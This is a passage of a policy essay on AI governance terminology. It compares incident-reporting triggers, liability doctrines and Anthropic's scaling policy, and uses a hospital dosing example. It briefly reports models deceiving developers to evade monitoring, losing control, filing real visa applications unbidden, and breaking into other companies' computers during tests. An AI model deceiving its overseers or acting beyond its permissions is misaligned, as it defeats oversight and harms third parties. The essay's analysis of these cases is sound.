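The essay doesn't give a case in which a company escaped some consequence because it had said "risk". A researcher could look for one by comparing how regulators, courts or customers treated similar injuries that companies described in different words, but nobody seems to have done this.

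A weaker version of the charge has better support. The 500 imaginary chatbot deaths fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a company could comply fully with that part of the law while the deaths continued. But it is the single-incident rule and the short list of dangers that exclude them. The legislature could have written the same limits into a law about "catastrophic harm", and New York's original bill, which used "critical harm", came close to doing so.

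### The first catastrophe

Critics of concentrating on existing harm usually argue that records of past harm can't include events that have never happened. A framework that acted only on proven harm would do nothing about AI-assisted pandemics until one had happened.

In 1937, American law did not require companies to test a medicine for safety. That year a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act. In 1938 Congress passed a law that required evidence of safety before sale.

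A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% every year. The chance of four years without one is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 66%

Four years can pass without a harm even if the danger is very high. If the chance of a harm were 50% each year, this would happen one time in 16.

The reply is limited because it works equally well for any disaster somebody can imagine. A regulator needs some evidence to choose among them, such as capability tests or near misses. The elixir law required companies to provide test results, so the agency didn't have to guess which products were poisonous.

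Pownall and Kanayama accept most of this. They recommend laws against current harms together with research on existential risks, as long as the research does not "overshadow urgent concerns". The remaining dispute is whether attention to one takes attention away from the other.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less worried about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation,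 or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so anxiety about AI does not appear to be a fixed quantity.

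A result of "no reduction" is only as good as the study's ability to detect one. Suppose each group in an experiment has 1,000 people, and their answers on a seven-point scale of worry typically differ from the average by 1.5 points. The study would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of:

2.8 × 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) = about 0.19 points

The study would probably detect a shift of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale but could miss a smaller one. That is sensitive enough to reject the idea that a few doomsday headlines make people stop caring about bias.

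The experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do, and they provide little evidence about institutions, where the distraction argument is more plausible. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with 50 inspectors who assigns 40 of them to biological weapons has ten left for hiring tools. Legislators' days in session and foundations' budgets are also limited. The British institute that dropped bias from its focus when it changed its name may be an example, although the government chose national security over bias, which is not quite the same as choosing future harms over present ones.

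To test whether the argument holds for institutions, researchers would need to compare how agencies and legislatures spent their time and money before and after existential risk became prominent. They would also need to estimate what these institutions would have done otherwise, because a growing agency could do more work on both existential risk and harms that have already happened.

### What do companies have to report?

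Incident databases depend on someone telling a journalist about an incident. The newer laws require developers to report incidents to the government, and the wording of each law determines whether they must report before anyone is hurt.

California's SB 53 has required reports of "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill still in committee, uses the same four headings as SB 53 but omits two conditions.

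| What happened | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Report if it results in death or bodily injury | Report |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Report | Report |
| The developer loses control of a model | Report if it causes death or bodily injury | Report |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

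*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the FRONTIER Act, says that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The July text supports that reading, since only the second trigger includes the word "harm". But the fourth applies only if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Theft of weights and loss of control are the only triggers that require neither harm nor evidence of increased risk.

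In California, stolen weights and loss of control must be reported only if they cause actual harm, but a model that deceives its developer can trigger a report without hurting anyone. FPF's description of the state laws as requiring actual harm, unlike the federal draft of June 2026, is therefore slightly too broad. The July bill added deception, which the June draft had left out.

California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and keeps the 24-hour one. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

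EU law has two reporting routes, and both start from harm. Providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious incident", which means one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

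The usual deadline for reporting is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. A breach of rights doesn't have to be serious to count, so a biased hiring tool could qualify more easily than under the OECD's definition of a serious incident. Because the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, this reporting requirement may not matter much until December 2027.

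Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for these reports and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

The same events can therefore be reportable in one place and invisible in another.

| Event | OECD's term | SB 53 | EU rules | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
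|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse catches a tenfold overdose | Hazard | No | No | No |
| A hiring tool illegally rejects women | Incident | No | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply | No |
| A model files 20 real visa applications by mistake | Probably a hazard | No | Probably not | Possibly, as loss of control |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and has not used them | Hazard | No | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | Yes |
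| A chatbot's advice leads to one death | Serious incident | No | Probably, if the rules cover the provider | No |

The stolen weights are a difficult case for Pownall and Kanayama's argument, because California's requirement of an actual injury lets a company whose model has been copied say nothing to the state until someone is injured. The FRONTIER Act requires the company to report the theft within three days. The hiring tool and the chatbot death support their argument, since neither American text covers these cases, however much evidence there is.

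Dropping the harm requirement has drawbacks too. The first trigger in the FRONTIER Act, read literally, covers an engineer who opens a folder of model weights without permission and closes it again. A developer facing a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation may report every such slip, and the official in charge would have to review them all. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control." The visa forms might qualify because the model did something nobody had told it to do, but a lawyer could argue that a model is still under control if its developer can switch it off at any moment.

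A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a careless company gets more time than a watchful one. California's law also lets members of the public submit reports, as the bill would, but an outsider is unlikely to know that a model has deceived its developer.

The July text is already partly out of date. On 19 November, Targeted News Service reported that Representative Trahan had released a summary of her revised bill. The full text is to follow, and the triggers could change. The White House has meanwhile acted without a statute. Hoefer reports that after the visa disclosure, the White House AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a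 process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

Mandatory reports could eventually provide a fairly complete count of at least a few kinds of event, which press coverage can't. The public would not see the individual cases, however. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, developers would report in confidence, and Congress would receive anonymised totals once a year, beginning by January 2028. California's law also provides for anonymised annual summaries. Researchers who want to know what happened in a particular incident will still depend on the company publishing an account or somebody talking to a reporter.

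## Who is held responsible under each word?

An incident report can explain what went wrong without establishing who should be held responsible. When the hospital's system orders a wrong dose, people could blame the developer that trained the model, the firm that built the ordering system around it, the managers who let it release orders unchecked, or an intruder with a forged letter. The German sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Ulrich Beck studied how modern societies assign blame for this kind of harm.

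### Luhmann's umbrella and Beck's glassworks

Luhmann distinguished risk from danger, most fully in *Risk: A Sociological Theory* (1991). People treat a possible loss as a risk when they trace it to somebody's decision, and as a danger when they trace it to an outside cause. In one of his examples, getting wet in the rain was a danger before umbrellas existed, but now it is a risk people take when they leave the umbrella at home.

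In Luhmann's terms, the same event can be a risk to one person and a danger to another. The manager who bought the hospital's system took a risk, but a patient who had no say in the purchase faces a danger. Luhmann thought better estimates would not end disputes between people who decide and people who live with the results, because they disagree about who caused the loss as well as how likely it is. His "danger" also differs from a "hazard" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is a potential source of harm regardless of who is to blame.

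Beck called the problem "organised irresponsibility", an idea he developed in *Gegengifte* (1988). Many institutions help to create a danger, each can say that it followed its own rules, and the law cannot hold any of them responsible for the damage. He wrote about a lead-crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Lead and arsenic had settled on the town and residents had rashes and headaches, but three other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants. The judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Beck concluded bitterly that the more polluters there are, the less any one of them is held to have done.

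Luhmann's theory predicts that AI companies will attribute the dangers they would rather not answer for to outsiders, such as criminals, foreign states or competitors, while the people affected will say that the companies chose to take those risks. Beck's theory predicts that each contributor will become harder to hold liable as more firms help to build a system, or as more developers sell equally dangerous models. Neither theory implies that using the word "risk" in a policy makes anybody responsible. A company can use the word throughout a policy and still treat the danger as an outside event that it did not choose.

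### The developer assesses itself

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer mostly has to show that it carried out the process it described.

Suppose one developer promises two weeks of outside testing and stops after 13 days, while another promises one afternoon and completes it. The first has broken its framework and the second has not, although the first knows far more about its model. If the second developer's model then caused a disaster, the developer might still have complied with this part of the law. The victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

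Self-assessment is also poor at catching bad assumptions. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing had rated the hazard from a faulty flight-control system by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. Two crews were unable to, and their planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An outsider who checked only that Boeing had completed a hazard assessment would have missed the bad assumption.

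SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of the developer's work. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. No federal statute requires such audits either, but according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

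The word "risk" seems to have little effect on who is held responsible. If California replaced "catastrophic risk" with "catastrophic hazard" throughout its law, developers would still write the rules they have to follow. Adding an auditor would change more, particularly if the auditor could criticise developers for writing weak rules as well as for breaking them.

### The state sets the levels

An unsigned policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), objects that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies instead set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. These levels would be based on the nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels.

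The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which is very little time given that they must also test the scale against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check the safeguards while models are still being built. They would not review content moderation or business decisions.

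Under a government scale of hazard levels, a developer can no longer argue that its model belongs at a lower level because its customers are trustworthy, since the level depends on what the model could do. But the paper uses its terms loosely. It calls for safeguards that match each "level of risk", and says examiners should deal with risks "before they become threats". The developer's responsibility depends mostly on the agencies' power to set the levels and the examiners' access. If Congress gave the same agencies the same powers over "risk levels", a developer would notice little difference, provided the levels still didn't depend on the developer's own estimates of likelihood.

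The paper says less about who is responsible when a model has every safeguard its level requires and still causes a disaster. The developer would argue that it met the government's requirements. Such arguments sometimes succeed, as when the Supreme Court ruled in the Roundup case that federal pesticide law barred state lawsuits over a missing cancer warning. A government that sets the levels makes some of the safety decisions itself, so it shares some of the blame.

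In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after a crash at sea, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A contractor doesn't lose this protection by failing to warn of dangers it should have known about but didn't.

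The framework paper argues that such protections can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. Under its proposal, a defence contractor could face civil liability if it knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented a system's abilities. That would be stricter than *Boyle* in one respect, because a company could not protect itself by ignoring a warning. However, the liability part of the proposal applies only to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so it would not help a hospital patient.

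### What would a duty to prevent harm require?

The British Parliament has been considering a different approach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons published on 18 November 2026, recommends several measures together, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Of the ten gaps it lists in Britain's arrangements, the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and the ninth is inadequate liability and redress.

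Read literally, a duty to prevent harm is about the outcome. A developer would fail in its duty if a patient was injured and meet it if nobody was, whatever procedures it had followed. The first gap on the committee's list shows why this reading is unlikely to work. If Parliament decided that one injury a year from the hospital's system was acceptable, the developer would presumably meet its duty even in a year when one person was hurt. The duty can't be enforced sensibly until somebody specifies which harms it covers.

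The committee thinks the government should make this decision, informed by researchers and accountable to Parliament. In Luhmann's terms, the remaining injuries would then be a risk that ministers had taken. Patients would know whom to complain to, but they might still have no way to claim compensation.

British workplace law shows how a duty could depend on both outcome and conduct. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck had overturned and killed its driver. The House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to identify exactly what the employer had done wrong. Once the prosecution had proved that the work exposed people to a real risk, the employer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

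A similar law for AI would help its victims, who, like the residents of Altenstadt, do not hold the evidence. A patient cannot inspect a developer's training records, but under the workplace rule the developer would have to produce them to defend itself. The important section of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the defendant and does not mention harm, hazard or threat.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that American senators were considering a milder rule, a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty concerns conduct, so a company could meet it and still cause a disaster. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and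 would override state AI laws. The power to block a release could matter more than the duty, because it would keep a company from selling the model, while the company might not have to pay damages until years later.

The British government defines AI safety in terms of harm but has not backed that definition with legal powers. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that ministers use the term to mean preventing harms from AI and limiting their effects, including harms that nobody intended. The definition comes from the government's introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Three years later, Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company does not have to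 act on the institute's view.

The committee's chair questioned the Prime Minister about this on 30 November. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister calls the day "the start of a new conversation about AI". He also quotes a letter in which the institute says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that nobody knows how far this will go. If a model that designs its successor makes a mistake, it may be harder to find a person who decided anything. But the company would still have decided to let the model do the work, much as the hospital decided to let its system release orders.

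### Can a company blame the attacker?

Describing a danger as a threat makes it natural to blame whoever carries it out. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the terrorist is obviously guilty, and the developer can present itself as another victim. Luhmann's theory would predict this, because a hostile outsider is a clearly external cause.

A threat analysis can focus on an adversary throughout and still identify decisions that other people could have made differently. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* starts from an imagined attack and examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it.

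Courts can also hold people other than the attacker responsible. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder assaulted and robbed a tenant in the hallway of a Washington apartment building. The landlord had reduced the building's security while crime there was rising, and a federal appeals court held the landlord liable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the general principle and treats the chance that somebody will commit a crime as a possible "hazard." If that chance is one of the hazards that make a person's conduct careless, the crime doesn't release that person from liability.

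A company's threat model could count against it in court. Anthropic's policy describes the small teams that might misuse a model to make a weapon, in some cases including their budgets and degrees. After an attack by such a team, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it, though it could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer threat models, which would be less useful to its engineers.

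Legislators can shift responsibility to the attacker whichever word is used. A 2005 law protects American gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, and in 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it to reject a suit by the Mexican government. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would give AI developers some similar protection after the largest disasters.

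OpenAI proposed a different division of responsibility in its October paper on cyber defence. It wants governments to require developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Control is a sensible starting point because each party can change only its own systems. A developer cannot change a hospital's passwords, for example. When OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI controlled the models and the test environment, and Hugging Face controlled the servers they reached. Both companies would have had duties under the proposal, although only OpenAI could have stopped the test.

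The principle works less well for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. After release, the developer no longer controls the copies, so a rule based only on control would place the fewest duties on a developer that had chosen to give it up. The British committee lists insufficient safeguards for such irreversible releases as one of its ten gaps. To hold the developer responsible after release, a law would have to cover the decision to publish the files.

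Developers can also hand responsibility to their customers by contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot a problem. The committee of MPs and peers wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent the harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), though his test was who could avoid an accident most cheaply. The developer would then normally be responsible for a flaw in the model, and the hospital for its decision to do without a pharmacist.

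### Why did Anthropic start to consider the whole industry?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, covered the risk from its own models. The company committed to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures could not keep up. Under an exception in version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger.

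Version 3.0, in February 2026, made this reasoning central. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors, such as publishing Risk Reports, from stronger safeguards it recommended for every developer. It dropped its general promise to pause, but said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The company argues that no single developer can make the world safe by stopping. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the rules.

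Some invented figures show what this depends on. Suppose three developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, making about 3% in total, and the most careful one stops. If the other two don't change, the total falls to 2%. But suppose they take over its customers, hurry, and learn nothing from its safety research, so that each now adds 1.6 points:

2 × 1.6% = 3.2%

The pause has then made the world slightly more dangerous. If each rival's share rises only to 1.2 points, the total is 2.4% and the pause has helped. The break-even point is 1.5 points each. Anthropic has good reasons to expect its rivals to react, but nobody has measured how much they would. Anthropic is making the estimate itself, and it gains from carrying on.

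Critics reply that all three developers can use the same argument. Each concludes that stopping alone would be pointless, so none stops and the total stays at 3%, although it would be zero if they all did. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it is a good reason for binding rules, which Anthropic supports in some form. It does not justify trusting any company's judgement in the meantime. The blogger thezvi's complaint about broken promises also applies, since one purpose of a promise is to bind a company when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed a draft, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger might build up gradually, with no single moment to trigger an alarm.

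The change fits both sociologists' predictions fairly well. Anthropic now treats its competitors' choices partly as an outside condition, like the rain in Luhmann's example, while the public sees several companies that have each decided to go ahead. The exception in version 2 resembled the defence in Altenstadt, where the presence of several glassworks made it harder to blame any one of them. But even under the old policy, outsiders could hold the company only to a public promise. No regulator enforced it, and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, as it eventually did.

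With the change, Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop at a certain level of risk. This didn't require a new definition of risk, because Anthropic could have kept the word, counted the whole industry's risk and still made that commitment.

### "Materially contribute" and "foreseeable"

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable" and a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would "materially contribute" to the disaster. The definition counts only the developer's contribution, even if a hospital that deploys the model carelessly or a user who asks it for a poison has done something much worse. Because the definition covers storage, a developer also has to consider whether the model could be stolen.

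"Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy than "cause". The usual test of causation in a civil case is whether the harm would probably have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. The fraud example can show the difference. The model raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, so of every three frauds that succeed with its help, about two would otherwise have failed:

(3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 67%

A victim could say that the model probably made the difference. If it had raised the rate only to 1.5%, the figure would be:

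(1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 33%

Under the usual test, no individual victim could then prove that the model caused their loss, even though it had made successful fraud 50% more common. Many people would call that increase a material contribution. On a simple reading of the test, a developer escapes liability unless its model at least doubles the danger.

Judges developed looser tests for cases like Beck's. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources in the same factory, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had materially contributed to his disease, which meant only that its share was more than negligible.

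In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed a woman to recover damages from the drug companies she sued in proportion to their shares of the market. She blamed her tumour on a drug that her mother had taken during pregnancy, but roughly 200 companies had made the drug and she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother's pills. If someone used a chatbot in an attack and nobody could identify which one, the same rule would make a developer with 30% of the market pay 30% of the damages. But the pills were chemically identical, and courts have usually refused to extend the rule to products that differ, as AI models do. A developer with better safeguards would also have a good case for paying less than its market share.

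These precedents concern compensation, whereas SB 53 uses "materially contribute" to define which dangers a developer must plan for and report. SB 53 gives injured people no new right to sue, so the phrase matters far less there than it would in a liability statute.

How hard a company has to look for dangers depends on what "foreseeable" means. If it covered only what the company had foreseen, a developer could reduce its responsibilities by testing less. Courts normally ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, so ignorance is not a complete defence. For a new technology, that standard depends heavily on what other developers test for. If four of the five leading companies check whether a model can design a toxin, the fifth will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. A court has little to compare a company with when none of the five runs that check.

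The texts also differ in how many people they make responsible.

| Text | Whose conduct it covers | What makes them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The frontier developer | A foreseeable risk that its conduct materially contributes to a catastrophe |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, with separate duties | Their role, which can change if a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system |
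| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Manufacturers, including makers of software and components | Damage from a defective product |
| OpenAI's October 2026 proposal | Developers, inference providers, deployers and users | Control of a system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer | The model's unintended actions against third parties |

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, may help an injured patient more than any policy on catastrophic risk. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive doesn't require anyone to decide whether the system posed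 a risk, a hazard or a threat before the accident.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Three bills in Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would give the federal government more power to check developers' work. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

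Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would add government evaluations to the company's own framework but would set no binding federal safety standards. The developer would still be responsible for choosing the safeguards, and the regulator would step in when a model looked dangerous enough to block. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would make the regulator partly responsible for every model it approved.

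The SAFE AI Act draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest on responsibility. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the hazard-scale paper suggests, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer, as several did during tests in 2026, the computer's owner could sue the developer. Older law treats people who keep tigers in roughly the same way, making them liable for what the tiger does, however strong the cage was, because they chose to keep it.

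The word "unintended" leaves some hard cases. A model that helps a terrorist design a weapon has done what its user intended, so victims might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. It is also unclear whether a wrong dose in the hospital would count as the model's action or the hospital's, since the hospital chose to let the system release orders.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

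Even a strict liability law can't make a company pay more than it has. A developer whose model caused a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so liability for a pandemic deters it little more than liability for a much smaller disaster. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund now provide about $16 billion. In return, the act caps the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any damage above the cap.

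## Are benefits weighed against the dangers?

Somebody has to decide in advance whether a danger is worth accepting. ISO/IEC Guide 51 leaves benefits out of its definition of risk, so they can only affect whether people find a risk tolerable. Regulators judge whether a risk is tolerable in several ways, some of which ignore benefits.

### Three rules for accepting a risk

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on risk. Dutch planning law doesn't normally allow new homes where an accident at a nearby chemical plant would have more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of killing somebody who stayed there all the time. The limit doesn't depend on how useful the plant's products are, so it is the same for a plant that makes cancer drugs as for one that makes nail varnish.

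British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to support every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal pointed out that not every road needed support, and compared the danger with the cost of preventing it, regardless of how useful the coal was.

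The third rule is to compare the risk with the benefit. Under ISO 14971, a medical-device manufacturer decides in advance which risks are acceptable and then reduces the risks of its device. If the manufacturer can't practicably reduce a risk to an acceptable level, it may consider whether the device's medical benefits outweigh that risk. For example, a pacemaker can cause a dangerous infection, but many patients would die without the device. Benefits here mean improvements in patients' health, patient care or public health, so the manufacturer's profits don't count.

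Under American law on toxic substances, regulators consider benefits, but only at a late stage. The original 1976 act let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", and the agency had to consider cost when deciding what was unreasonable. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown it chose the least burdensome way to control the danger.

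Since Congress changed the act in 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it is, the agency must eliminate the unreasonable part. It considers costs and the chemical's benefits only when choosing how to do so, and can grant temporary exemptions for critical uses with no feasible safer substitute. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to convert their plants. The use of chlorine to disinfect drinking water affected the timetable, but not the finding that asbestos was dangerous.

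### The hospital under each rule

Mistakes in handwritten orders injured three of the hospital's patients a year, and the AI system injures one. Its absolute risk, meaning the risk it poses without any comparison, is one injury a year. Its marginal risk is the difference it makes:

1 injury − 3 injuries = −2 injuries a year

The hazard is still there, because the system can still release orders that no one has checked.

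If the fixed limit is two injuries a year, the hospital can use the system and should probably have stopped ordering by hand long ago. If the limit is half an injury a year, it can't use the system. If that lower limit applies only to AI, the hospital has to go back to ordering by hand, and two more patients a year get hurt than with the system.

Under the British rule, the hospital would have to consider the bedside check, which costs €300,000 a year and prevents 0.8 injuries. Suppose the hospital values preventing an injury at €200,000:

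0.8 injuries × €200,000 = €160,000 a year

The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs almost twice what it saves. But the hospital can refuse it only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British regulators suggested that a precaution could cost up to twice its benefit where the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times where it was high. Even the lower multiple would justify spending €320,000, so the hospital should add the check.

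A simple comparison of risk and benefit favours the system even without the check, since the system prevents two injuries a year overall. But under ISO 14971, if the remaining risk is too high without the check and the check is practicable, the manufacturer must add it before weighing risk against benefit.

The marginal risk also depends on the alternative the system is compared with. If a pharmacist reviewed every order and missed one wrong order in ten, the system would cause 0.1 injuries a year. Letting it release orders unchecked would add 0.9 injuries a year compared with that arrangement. Someone selling the system would prefer to compare it with the old handwritten orders.

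### What if the injuries fall on different patients?

Suppose the hospital treats 100,000 adults and 2,000 children a year, and the three injuries from handwritten orders fell on both groups in proportion to their numbers. The AI system, however, is bad at adjusting doses for a child's weight, and the one patient it injures each year is always a child. A child's chance of injury changes as follows:

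Ordering by hand: 3 ÷ 102,000 = 1 in 34,000

Ordering by AI: 1 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in 2,000

Total injuries have fallen by two-thirds, but the danger to each child is 17 times higher. The marginal risk is about 2.94 fewer injuries a year for adults and 0.94 more for children.

| Rule | Injury equally likely for every patient | Injury always falls on a child |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 for any group of patients | Accept | Reject, because the risk to children is 1 in 2,000 |
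| Reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable | Accept with the bedside check | Accept only with extra protection for children, such as a pharmacist who reviews their orders |
| Compare total injuries | Accept | Accept |
| Compare injuries separately for adults and children | Accept | Accept for adults, reject for children |

The best solution is probably to use the system for adults and keep ordering by hand for children, which would cause about 0.06 injuries a year. The hospital would miss this solution if it looked only at the total. ISO 14971 allows this approach, because a manufacturer can change a device's intended use if its benefits don't justify the risk. American toxic-substances law also requires the EPA to consider groups who are unusually exposed or vulnerable.

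### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's policy addresses benefits more explicitly than most AI companies' policies do. Each Risk Report must contain a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report.

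If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

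The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. This is valuable because a reader could otherwise mistake a small marginal risk for a small absolute one.

Anthropic uses "absolute" in two senses, though. In the policy, absolute risk is what remains after the company's own safeguards. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the hospital example, the absolute risk in the policy's sense is one injury a year. If 1,000 similar hospitals used the same system, the absolute risk in the report's sense would be 1,000 injuries a year.

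### What does Anthropic count as a benefit?

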